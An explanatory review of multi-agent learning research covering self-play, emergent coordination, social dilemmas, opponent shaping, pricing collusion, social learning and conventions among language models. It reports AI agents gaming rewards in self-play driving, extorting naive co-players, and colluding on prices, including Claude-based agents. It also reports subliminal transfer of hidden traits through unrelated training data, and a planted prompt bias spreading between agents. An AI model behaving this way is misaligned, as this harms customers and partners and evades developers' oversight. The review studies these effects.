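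Forgetting can also make agents cycle through the same strategies. If the current agents no longer know how to beat a strategy from early in training, that strategy can return. The usual remedy is to have agents play against a varied set of their predecessors as well as the latest version. Leibo and colleagues add that some forgetting is harmless. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, rediscovered several opening patterns that human experts use, then dropped some of them for new ones.

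*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) describes two more ways self-play can stall. An agent that loses whatever it does gets no information about how to improve, and one that keeps winning may settle on a narrow style and be as vulnerable to a new opponent as Littman's soccer players were.

The agents may also run out of things to discover. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) says that an autocurriculum could in theory keep producing innovations indefinitely, limited only by the strategies the environment allows and by how much the agents can learn. Hide-and-seek was close to the environment's limit, and Baker and colleagues thought it unlikely that their arena would produce anything beyond the six strategies. Getting more would require somebody to build a richer world, which brings back part of the problem problem.

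### How little carried over to new tasks

Baker and colleagues tested whether competing at hide-and-seek had taught agents general skills that would help them learn other tasks with the same objects. They trained the agents further on five such tasks: counting objects, remembering where a box was, locking boxes in the right order, arranging boxes to match a plan and building a shelter around an object. They compared the results with those of agents trained from scratch and agents first trained to seek novelty.

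The hide-and-seek players did slightly better than both on three of the five tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that the earlier training did not "drastically improve" performance or learning speed. The players could move boxes precisely enough to build shelters in every game, but they needed a lot more training to use that skill elsewhere. OpenAI thought this was because the network had learned its skills in a tangled form that was hard to adapt, and it expected more varied worlds to help. The experiment is good evidence that competition can produce a long series of new behaviours, but it gives little reason to think those behaviours add up to general intelligence.

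### What the agents coordinated, and how

The hiders had to divide the work of fetching and locking objects in the short time before the seekers could move. They had no message channel, but they could see one another and the objects. A locked box stays where it is, so a hider that sees one can tell the job is done.

Agents that train together can also learn actions that complement each other without paying attention to each other during the game. If one hider always blocks the left doorway and the other always blocks the right, the result looks like teamwork even if neither notices what the other is doing. Viewers can't tell from a video of a successful game whether the hiders are responding to each other or following fixed habits. Experiments with agents that played football or pursuit games did more to distinguish the two.

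Liu and colleagues simulated two-a-side football between players with ball-shaped bodies and two arms. They trained a population of 32 agents and drew four at random for every match. Each agent was rewarded for scoring and penalised for conceding, and also got small individual rewards for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal. Neither of these individual rewards was for passing. Players trained only on the reward for moving towards the ball would all learn to chase it.

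The researchers let the weight of each reward evolve. When an agent's expected win rate against another fell below 47%, it could inherit the stronger agent's network and reward settings, with small random changes. Agents that gave too much weight to chasing the ball lost matches, so that weight soon shrank. The individual rewards got the players moving, and selection by match results then favoured those that played as a team. Teammates first crowded around the ball and later spread out. Passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over the same distance, whose frequency had stayed level.

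Liu and colleagues also set up a test in which a player had the ball, with two opponents in front and a teammate waiting on one side. They ran it 100 times with the teammate on each side, using the same agent at two points in its training.

| | After 5 billion steps | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, teammate on one side | 0 | 76 |
| Passes, teammate on the other side | 31 | 56 |
| Interceptions, teammate on one side | 100 | 24 |
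| Interceptions, teammate on the other side | 90 | 27 |

The researchers tested whether players took account of one another by changing one part of what a player observed and measuring how much its choice of action shifted. Like the test for positive listening, this shows an effect and not just a correlation. As training went on, the teammate's position influenced a player's choices more, and it had more influence than either opponent's position, so the players were responding to each other, at least in part.

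In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022) studied three pursuers trying to catch a faster evader. They use the term "implicit signal" for the information that an agent's physical position gives its teammates, whether or not the agent intends to convey it. Each pursuer learned separately, gaining 50 points when the team caught the evader and losing 0.1 at every step until then.

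The trained pursuers could catch the evader even when they moved at half its speed. Grupen and colleagues compared them with pursuers that ran straight at the evader, pursuers that followed a hand-designed strategy for encircling it, and pursuers that had the same training but couldn't see one another. All three alternatives failed once the pursuers' speed dropped to 80% of the evader's. The pursuers that couldn't see one another had learned fixed roles, each always closing in from the same angle, which wasn't enough against a much faster evader. Those that could see one another kept rough roles but adjusted them during the chase.

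The researchers also measured the mutual information between one pursuer's move and a teammate's next move. It reached 0.375 bits per step for the trained pursuers and never exceeded 0.15 for the alternatives. However, it also rose slightly at low speeds for pursuers that ran straight at the evader and ignored one another, so an increase can occur when agents react to the same thing rather than to each other.

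The evader followed a fixed rule and never learned, so the researchers had to increase the difficulty themselves rather than rely on an autocurriculum, as in hide-and-seek. They started the pursuers at 1.2 times the evader's speed and gradually slowed them down. At first, they also had the pursuers practise running straight at the evader. When they left out either part, the pursuers failed to learn.

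### Newer worlds and ready-made knowledge

Much of the recent work uses pretrained models, which start with a great deal of knowledge. In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker. A pretrained model controlled both agents, seeing the arena through camera-like images and acting by writing short programs. After each round of five games, each agent reviewed what had happened and added lessons to a written playbook. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (within about 20 games), and seekers were using ramps by round 10 (within about 50).

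Chi and colleagues warn against comparing this result directly with the 25 million and 100 million games of 2019. The earlier agents had to discover how objects move, while a pretrained model starts with knowledge of what a ramp is for. Its training data may even have included accounts of the OpenAI experiment. The new result shows that such a model can use that knowledge after a little practice, but not that competition can teach an agent what a ramp is for.

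Other researchers use pretrained models to keep the sequence of challenges going. Dharna and colleagues had a language model write the players' strategies as computer code and propose new ones based on the results of each contest. Their most successful version kept an archive of strategies, adding a new one if it differed enough from the rest or beat the one it most resembled. In a game of tag between a car and a runner, this version produced a wide range of strategies, the best of which outperformed strong ones designed by people.

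In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) used a model that can watch video to choose the next task for teams in the strategy game StarCraft. In one case a team was losing every match, but the recordings showed it gaining a clear advantage in numbers and then squandering it. The model chose to continue with the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%. Wins and losses alone would not have revealed the team's early progress. Here a model chooses the challenges, whereas in hide-and-seek they came from the other team.

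Self-play is also used in simulated driving, where cars have to coordinate mostly by watching one another move. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites earlier work in which self-play across thousands of recorded traffic scenes produced drivers that reached their goals more than 99% of the time, with few collisions. The drivers in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) negotiated intersections without colliding, but they ignored stop signs and earned reward improperly at traffic lights. They also relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate, perhaps because a car trained only with copies of itself has little reason to prepare for a driver who won't give way.

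*SPACeR* (2025) addresses this problem by adding a reward for driving that is likely under a model of human drivers, much as Facebook's researchers used a frozen partner to keep their bots close to English. Learning alongside copies doesn't always help. In *DriveZero* (2026), up to ten other cars shared the main car's learning policy. The resulting drivers did about as well on average as drivers trained with only one car learning, despite receiving twice as many updates.

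## Social dilemmas and simulated markets

In hide-and-seek, agents shared their teammates' interests and opposed everyone else's. In social dilemmas, agents' interests partly align and partly conflict. Cooperating takes a single choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can take hundreds of actions in a simulated world, where agents have to learn how to cooperate as well as whether it benefits them.

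### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied two games of this kind. Neither has a "cooperate" button, so the researchers had to show that the games were social dilemmas at all. They took some policies that behaved cooperatively and others that didn't, paired them in every combination and averaged the rewards. Call an agent's average reward R if both cooperate, P if both defect, T if it defects against a cooperator, and S if it cooperates with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if

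R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

The first three conditions mean that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, being exploited, and taking turns at exploiting each other. The last condition gives agents a reason to defect anyway, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). This definition also covers the stag hunt, where the only reason to defect is fear.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which grow back after a while. Each agent also has a beam, and hitting the other agent twice removes it from the game for a set time. Hits earn no reward, but the shooter has the apples to itself while its rival is gone. The agents were separate Q-learners. After 40 million steps, they used the beam often if apples were scarce or if removal lasted a long time, and less often if apples were plentiful. When the rate of beam use changed during training, it almost always rose.

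In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that distance. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the distance was longer. Some wolves found each other and then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

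When the researchers gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that the extra capacity helped agents learn the harder skill in each game, which was hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack. They compared only two network sizes, but the opposite results are a good reason to doubt that more capable agents will automatically be more cooperative, or less. Nobody could have predicted the difference from a payoff table alone, since both games can reduce to the same prisoner's dilemma.

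Agents also defected more readily in both of these games when they gave more weight to later rewards. This is surprising because patience usually helps cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a patient agent has more to lose from retaliation. In Gathering, patient agents probably defected more because removing a rival brings extra apples only later.

### Learning with the other agent's learning in mind

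A naive learner improves its policy as if the other agent's policy were fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a learner that accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns. The method, known as LOLA, started a line of research on opponent shaping.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected discounted reward. A naive learner follows the rule

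θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

where ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which changing θ₁ raises V₁ fastest, and δ sets the size of the step. It climbs its own value while θ₂ stays put.

A shaping learner assumes that agent 2 is about to take a naive step of its own:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

It therefore tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its value after that step. If the step is small,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

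Agent 1 can change Δθ₂, because agent 2's best direction depends on how agent 1 behaves. Taking the gradient with respect to θ₁, and treating ∇₂V₁ as a constant for simplicity, gives the LOLA rule:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The extra term multiplies two quantities. The first, ∇₂V₁, is how much agent 1 gains or loses as agent 2's policy changes. The second, ∇₁∇₂V₂, is how a change in agent 1's policy would change agent 2's next update. The term therefore pushes agent 1 towards behaviour that shapes agent 2's learning to agent 1's benefit. If agent 2 isn't learning, η is zero and the extra term disappears, leaving the naive rule.

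The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows what this does in practice. In Foerster and colleagues' version, both agents get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Cooperating always costs an agent 1 point and gives the other agent 2 points. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p if agent 2 cooperated in the last round, and with probability q if it defected. Each time agent 2 cooperates, its total discounted reward changes by

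−1 + 2γ(p − q)

Early in training, agent 1 acts roughly at random, so p and q are about equal and agent 2 loses a point by cooperating. The same is true for agent 1, so two naive learners gradually learn to defect. A shaping learner has a reason to raise p and lower q, because this makes cooperation benefit agent 2, and agent 2's cooperation gives agent 1 2 points a round. At the extreme, p = 1 and q = 0, which is tit-for-tat. With the γ of 0.96 used in the experiments, agent 2 then gains 0.92 points each time it cooperates.

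The experiments came out much as the algebra suggests. The table gives average rewards per round.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| Shaping | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Shaping | Shaping | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Pairs of shaping learners mostly learned tit-for-tat. An agent that assumed its opponent was also a shaping learner gained nothing from doing so (it scored −1.17 and its opponent −1.14).

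These results relied on exact formulas for each agent's value. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from play, pairs of shaping learners still averaged −1.17. The researchers also tried a game in which a red and a blue agent collect coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took whatever they could reach. About 80% of the coins that shaping learners took were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters. When they had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour instead, this fell to about 60%, only a little better than agents that ignored colour.

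### From reciprocity to extortion

The rule does not make the shaping learner fair. Agent 2 gains by cooperating if 2γ(p − q) is greater than 1, so p − q only has to exceed 0.52. Agent 1 can therefore choose p = 0.6 and q = 0. A well-trained agent 2 will cooperate every time, because defecting would bring it −2 a round. Agent 1 cooperates in 60% of rounds and earns −0.6 on average, while agent 2 earns −1.8, barely better than if both defected. Strategies like this are called extortion. The unequal rewards in the experiments when a shaping learner met a naive one are consistent with this.

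LOLA agents wrongly assume that their opponent is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that whether two LOLA agents cooperate depends on how many of the opponent's updates each agent looks ahead. When they look only a few updates ahead, the opponent each agent imagines is still close to the real one, which is also an extortioner and hard to extort, so cooperating works better. When they look many updates ahead, the imagined opponent has become a naive learner that is easy to extort, so each agent tries to extort the other and both do badly. When the researchers froze one of these policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the new learner did give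 in to unfair cooperation.

Meulemans and colleagues also developed a method in which an agent watches a co-player learn over many episodes, without needing to see inside its network. Groups made up only of these shaping agents got stuck in mutual defection, but groups that also contained naive learners did not. By playing against naive learners, the shaping agents learned that their own behaviour could change what others did, and so learned to extort them. When two extortioners met, training moved both towards cooperation. The trained agents cooperated with each other but kept extorting the naive learners, even though they were never told which kind they were facing. Capable agents that cooperate with each other may therefore still exploit less capable partners.

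Shaping does not always leave the naive partner worse off. In a version of Cleanup, apples grow faster when somebody cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns no reward. The shaping agents got naive partners to do more than their share of the cleaning, yet those partners still earned more than naive partners paired with agents trained by rival methods.

Shaping also works on language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to play repeated games by choosing one letter per round. The shaper's weights changed only after 100 rounds and its opponent's after every 20, so training rewarded the shaper for influencing what the opponent learned in between. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners each got 1 point a round by defecting. When one was a shaper, it got 3.96 points a round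 and its opponent got 0.10.

The opponent could have guaranteed at least 1 point by always defecting, so part of the shaper's success must come from how poorly the opponent learned. The researchers tested only one small model, and more capable learners may be harder to exploit. In the stag hunt, the same method helped both players. Without a shaper, 90% of runs ended with both hunting hares, and the average reward was 1.30. With one, both learned to hunt the stag, and the average reward was 3.96.

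### Adapting within a single game

In most of these experiments, one agent shapes another by influencing how its weights change. Agents can also adapt within an episode while their weights stay fixed. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether this ability could replace the naive learner.

Their agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per episode. In half of the episodes an agent faced another learning agent, and in the rest it faced a fixed strategy chosen at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its moves. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both training methods the researchers tried.

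The agents defected if the researchers removed either the variety of opponents or the uncertainty about them. Agents trained only with another learner, or told at the start who they were facing, had no reason to become good at reading opponents.

Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent within an episode and switch to the best reply. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it by exploiting its readiness to adapt. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the episode, and the changes to their weights then reinforced this cooperation.

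This is strong evidence about how cooperation arose in this game, because the researchers built each stage and removed the conditions they thought necessary. They suggest the approach could scale up, since language models already adapt within a conversation and learn from varied data. But the experiment used small networks and a single game with two moves. It also leaves open how the agents would treat a partner that adapts to them but doesn't push back, such as the frozen agent in the second stage.

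### Tests with unfamiliar co-players

Melting Pot, a collection of test worlds from DeepMind, measures whether cooperation carries over to unfamiliar co-players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 test scenarios, with co-players that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents under test already know the game world but have never met some of the other players, and they get no extra training to adjust to them. A poor score is therefore more likely to reflect trouble with the unfamiliar players than with the game.

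Concordia does something similar with language models in worlds described in text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest. In "resident" tests, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent and a few came from the organisers. This shows whether a group keeps cooperating when outsiders are present, including uncooperative ones. In "visitor" tests, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to pick up the others' habits.

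Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same language model, Gemma 2 9B. The teams wrote the code around the model, such as its memory and the instructions it received, and the agents didn't learn by training together. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best theoretically possible. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions.

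Several teams reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so the teams may have fitted their code too closely to those scenarios. The model was small even for 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The gap between practice and test scores is more informative, because Littman's soccer players and the signalling agents that couldn't understand their own copies showed the same weakness.

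One of the contest's scenarios is about a strike. A worker who strikes alone loses wages, but if enough workers strike, the boss has to raise everybody's pay. Striking counts as cooperation, although the boss pays for it. A high cooperation score measures what the players in a dilemma achieve together and doesn't account for harm to anyone else.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Two competing shops face a dilemma of the same form. Each can gain customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. A price war is mutual defection between the shops, but it is also how the market should work for their customers, who pay more if anything helps the shops cooperate.

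Researchers could only infer collusion at the German petrol stations from the prices, but in a simulation they can examine the policies themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs sell similar products. In every period, each program chose one of 15 prices, knowing only what both had charged in the period before. Both chose at random at first and experimented less over time. They could not send messages, and each was rewarded only for its own profit.

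For a product that costs 1 to make, competition in this market leads to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge about 1.92. The researchers measured where the programs ended up between the two with

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N the profit under competition and π_M the profit under perfect collusion. Under competition each firm earns about 0.22 per period, and under perfect collusion about 0.34. A Δ of 85% therefore means a profit of about 0.32.

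The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, running the market 1,000 times for each. The average Δ was always between 70% and 90%. With the settings they examined most closely, it was 85% for two firms, 64% for three and 56% for four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since programs that had learned badly might also overcharge. Economists therefore look for a scheme of reward and punishment that makes it unprofitable to cut prices. To test for one, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, for example to about 1.54 when both had been charging 1.78. The two then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted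 profit of the program that made it, typically by 3% to 4%.

If the first price cut was small, both programs followed it with larger ones, which would be odd if prices were merely drifting back to their earlier level. When the researchers removed the programs' memory or made them give little weight to future profits, most of the extra profit disappeared. A program without memory can't punish a price cut, and one that disregards future profits isn't deterred by punishment. Together, these results are convincing evidence that the programs had learned to collude.

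It is less clear whether this could happen in a real market, partly because the programs learn slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before then, that faster learning methods exist, and that firms could train their programs in simulation before using them.

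They tested that last idea themselves, with mixed results. When they paired trained programs with new rivals, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old rival. Δ then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Training in advance would therefore not produce collusion immediately, but it could make collusion emerge considerably sooner.

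The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one. The researchers varied it in several ways, and collusion weakened but didn't disappear. Δ was 70% to 80% when demand fluctuated at random and just under 60% when a rival kept entering and leaving the market. But they made these changes one at a time and didn't test different kinds of programs against each other. They also point out that in a real market a rival may cut its price because its costs have fallen. Collusion may be harder to sustain if a program can't distinguish this from an attempt to win customers.

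Like Q-learners before them, language-model agents have colluded in simulated markets. For example, agents running on Anthropic's Claude have fixed prices, and agents have formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a contest between AI-run vending businesses.

Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements between firms, and these programs made none. Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead demand a copy of a firm's pricing program and test in a simulated market how it responds to a rival's price cut, which they can't do with a human manager.

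## Skills, conventions and faults that pass from agent to agent

The pricing programs adapted to each other over hundreds of thousands of periods. An agent could learn much faster by watching a more skilled co-player, as people and many animals do. Psychologists call this social learning. Agents trained only on their own reward may not learn this way, since nobody rewards them for paying attention to others.

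### When agents learn from experts

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* with a game called Goal Cycle. Three identical tiles lie on a 13-by-13 grid, and agents have to keep visiting them in a hidden order. An agent earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches and for each correct tile after that, and loses 1.5 points for each wrong one. A novice played alongside two trained experts, which knew no more about the order than it did. Agents earned nothing for teaching or imitating.

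Ordinary reinforcement learning failed. In every run, the novices learned to touch one tile and then stop. Ndousse and colleagues explain why with a simpler example, in which the only reward lies behind a locked door. A novice watches an expert fetch a key and open the door, but doesn't reach the reward itself. One common training method changes the novice's weights in the direction

Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Rₜ

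where Rₜ is the discounted reward from step t onwards. Every Rₜ is zero, so the whole sum is zero, and watching the expert has taught the novice nothing.

The researchers therefore gave the network a second task, which was to predict what the agent would see next. Training reduced the average error

(1/T) Σ | sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁ |

where ŝₜ₊₁ is the prediction. A door that opens unexpectedly produces an error, so it changes the weights even if the novice earns nothing. To predict well, the network also has to anticipate the expert's movements. With this addition, most novices ended up scoring higher than the experts. They waited while the experts tried out the tiles and paid the penalties, then followed them along the right route.

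Agents that had the prediction task but no experts still stopped after one tile. Novices also came to rely on the experts only when there was a penalty for mistakes. When the researchers removed it, novices learned to explore for themselves. The novices could also see how well other agents were doing, because agents turned from red to blue as they collected rewards and back to red after a mistake. The researchers did not report any training without this cue, so it is unclear whether the novices needed it.

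The novices also followed new experts in an unfamiliar maze, and did better there than agents trained alone, even when two other agents were wandering at random. But novices could also become dependent on company. After about 500,000 episodes, one was getting better with others and worse alone. When the researchers switched it to 75% solo episodes and 25% with experts, it performed well both with experts and alone, and its solo performance surpassed that of agents that had only ever trained alone.

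### Remembering a route after the demonstrator leaves

Those novices could follow an expert, but they had not learned to remember its route once it had gone. To train an agent that could, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, built a 3D version of the game with uneven ground, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. An agent gains 1 point for touching the next sphere in the hidden order and loses 1 point for touching a wrong one. The reverse order also counts as correct, so a random order of n spheres is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. The demonstrator was a scripted bot that knew the order.

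During the tests, the agent's weights were fixed and the courses were new to it. Anything it learned about a course had to come from that episode. The researchers measured this learning with

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ (A_half − A_solo) / E

where CT stands for cultural transmission and E is the demonstrator's score. The other three terms are the agent's scores with the demonstrator present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only.

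Suppose the demonstrator scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20 if the demonstrator stays throughout and 10 if the demonstrator leaves halfway, so CT = ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route scores 20 in both cases, so CT = 1. An agent that does equally well with or without the demonstrator has a CT of 0, however skilled it is.

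The researchers used five training ingredients and tested what happened without each one, training ten agents per condition. The last comparison in the table used more complex courses than the others.

| Ingredient | What it does | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Carries information from one step to the next | Score of zero |
| Expert | Shows a rewarded route | Score of zero, because the agent learns to avoid the spheres |
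| Attention loss | Trains the network to predict where the co-player is | Score of zero, because the agent treats the bot as background noise |
| Dropout | Makes the bot vanish and reappear during an episode | The agent follows but does not remember |
| Automatic domain randomisation | Makes courses harder as the agent improves | Half the CT with courses of random difficulty, and hardly any learning if all are hard from the start |

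The last ingredient was to vary the range of courses during training so that copying the bot stayed worthwhile. When the researchers trained agents only on small, empty courses with four spheres, CT rose to 0.75 as the agents learned to follow the bot, then approached 1 as they learned to remember what it had shown them. CT then fell back towards 0 while their scores kept rising, because they had learned to find the order by trying out spheres and no longer needed the bot. Agents trained without a bot never discovered this method, so copying was a step towards learning it. The training program therefore widened the range of courses whenever CT rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when CT fell below 0.75.

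An agent that scores well alongside a co-player may be copying it, or the co-player's presence may simply prompt the agent to explore. To distinguish the two, Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed a test from research on animals. Each course has two equally good directions, and the bot demonstrates only one. In 1,000 trials, every full circuit that the agent completed went in the demonstrated direction, which is strong evidence of copying. The agent could also learn from recordings of a human player, though the only person recorded was a member of the research team.

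### Following a bad demonstrator

Suppose the rewarded order is A, B, C, D, E, but the demonstrator goes A, C, E, B, D. No two consecutive spheres on this route are neighbours in the rewarded order, so a follower gains a point at the first sphere and loses one at every sphere after that. After 20 spheres its score is −18, compared with 0 for an agent that stood still.

Bhoopchand and colleagues ran a similar test, in which a bot demonstrated a wrong route for half an episode and then left. The agent followed the bot and kept repeating the wrong route after it had gone. In an earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the bot switched from a correct route to a wrong one, and the agent still followed it. The network received the agent's latest reward as an input, so it had the information needed to detect the problem. But the demonstrators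 in training had been nearly perfect, so the agent had never needed to check whether it should follow them. The researchers illustrate these failures with single episodes, so it is not known how often they happen.

The agent coped better with a bot that made some random movements than with one that took the wrong route, probably because the first was still heading for the right spheres. The agent could learn and remember a route when up to 30% of the bot's movements were random, and could still follow the bot when 50% were.

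Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training agents with a variety of demonstrators, including some with different goals, so that the agents learn whom to copy and when to explore alone. Ndousse and colleagues trained novices with less skilled experts. These novices still did better than agents trained alone, but only one run in five produced a novice that beat its experts, whereas most runs with good experts did. The weaker experts were still trying to visit the tiles in the right order, so the experiment doesn't show whether novices would learn to ignore a misleading expert.

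### How language models settle on a name

Language models can also pick up habits from one another after their training is finished. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied one such habit, the use of an arbitrary name, as in Lewis's signalling game. The experiments used groups of 24 agents, with every agent in a group a copy of the same model. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included the results of its last five encounters, but not the fact that it belonged to a group.

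With each of the four models tested (three versions of Meta's Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), all the agents came to use the same letter. This happened within about 15 rounds for three of the models and took longer for the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, even though all were equally good. One reason is that agents sometimes started with a preference. When the whole alphabet was available, almost every agent chose A on its first move, so the groups always settled on A. But preferences also appeared in groups whose agents started with none.

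The researchers traced this in a game with only two names, Q and M. On its first move, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. After a match it nearly always kept its letter (99.4%), and after a mismatch it nearly always switched (97.3%). The difference appeared after two mismatches in a row:

- An agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 84.8% of the time.
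- An agent that had played Q and then M chose Q next only 45.1% of the time.

These two figures would be the same if the model treated the letters alike. The chance of choosing M on the third move, averaged over the eight most likely histories, was 56.3%. Other agents then encountered M more often, so they were more likely to match on M and keep it.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test groups of agents as well as individuals. This is good advice, but a tester could find the bias in this case without building a group. The agents were unbiased only on their first two moves, and the bias comes from how a single model responds to certain histories, which a tester could supply directly. It is harder to know which histories to try when a task has more than two options.

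Most groups kept a name once they had settled on it. The researchers then added committed agents, which always used the other name, to find the smallest share that could convert everyone else. In laboratory experiments with people, this share has been about 25%. For the language models it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group was using. It took fewer committed agents to overturn a name that groups rarely chose for themselves, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned such a name even without committed agents. If there were too few committed agents to convert a group, it ended up using both names.

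The 2% figure amounts to one agent in a group of 48, but the agents in that group remembered only three encounters instead of five, which probably made them easier to convert. The agents also had no reason to prefer one letter over another. They might resist more if a new convention conflicted with their instructions or training.

*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) found a similar pattern with opinions. Neutral agents running on Llama 3.2 moved towards the views of agents that never changed their minds, and they moved further and faster than a standard mathematical model of social influence would predict. The shift was not simply proportional to how many of the unchanging agents they were exposed to. The neutral agents also began to justify their opinions in similar words.

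### Traits hidden in training data

The committed agents pushed their name openly. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a way in which one model can pass on a trait without mentioning it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the set-up:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. The teacher produces data that has nothing to do with the trait, such as lists of numbers.
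3. The researchers train a "student" model on that data.
4. They ask the student about its preferences, and it sometimes turns out to love cats as well.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The trait did not usually pass from teacher to student unless both were built on the same base model, the underlying network before any further training.

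The condition makes sense if the trait lies in how a network produces numbers rather than in what the numbers mean. If the teacher is a copy of the student with slightly altered weights, training the student to produce the teacher's numbers pushes its weights towards the teacher's, so it acquires the trait too. A student with a different network can learn to produce the same numbers through quite different changes, which may not give it the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step.

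The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a low-compute form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so this explanation is harder to check for its models.

Researchers agree that the transfer occurs in at least some conditions, and it could matter wherever companies train models on text that other models wrote. Removing every mention of cats from the data would not remove the trait. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) warns that developers might be unable to trace such a fault to its source model.

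### Faults that spread through messages

Subliminal learning requires someone to train the student. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar could happen when agents only exchange messages. They added text to one agent's prompt that biased the agent towards a concept without referring to that concept. They then measured how often the other agents mentioned the concept, using two arrangements of six agents. The bias weakened with distance from the first agent but persisted throughout the network.

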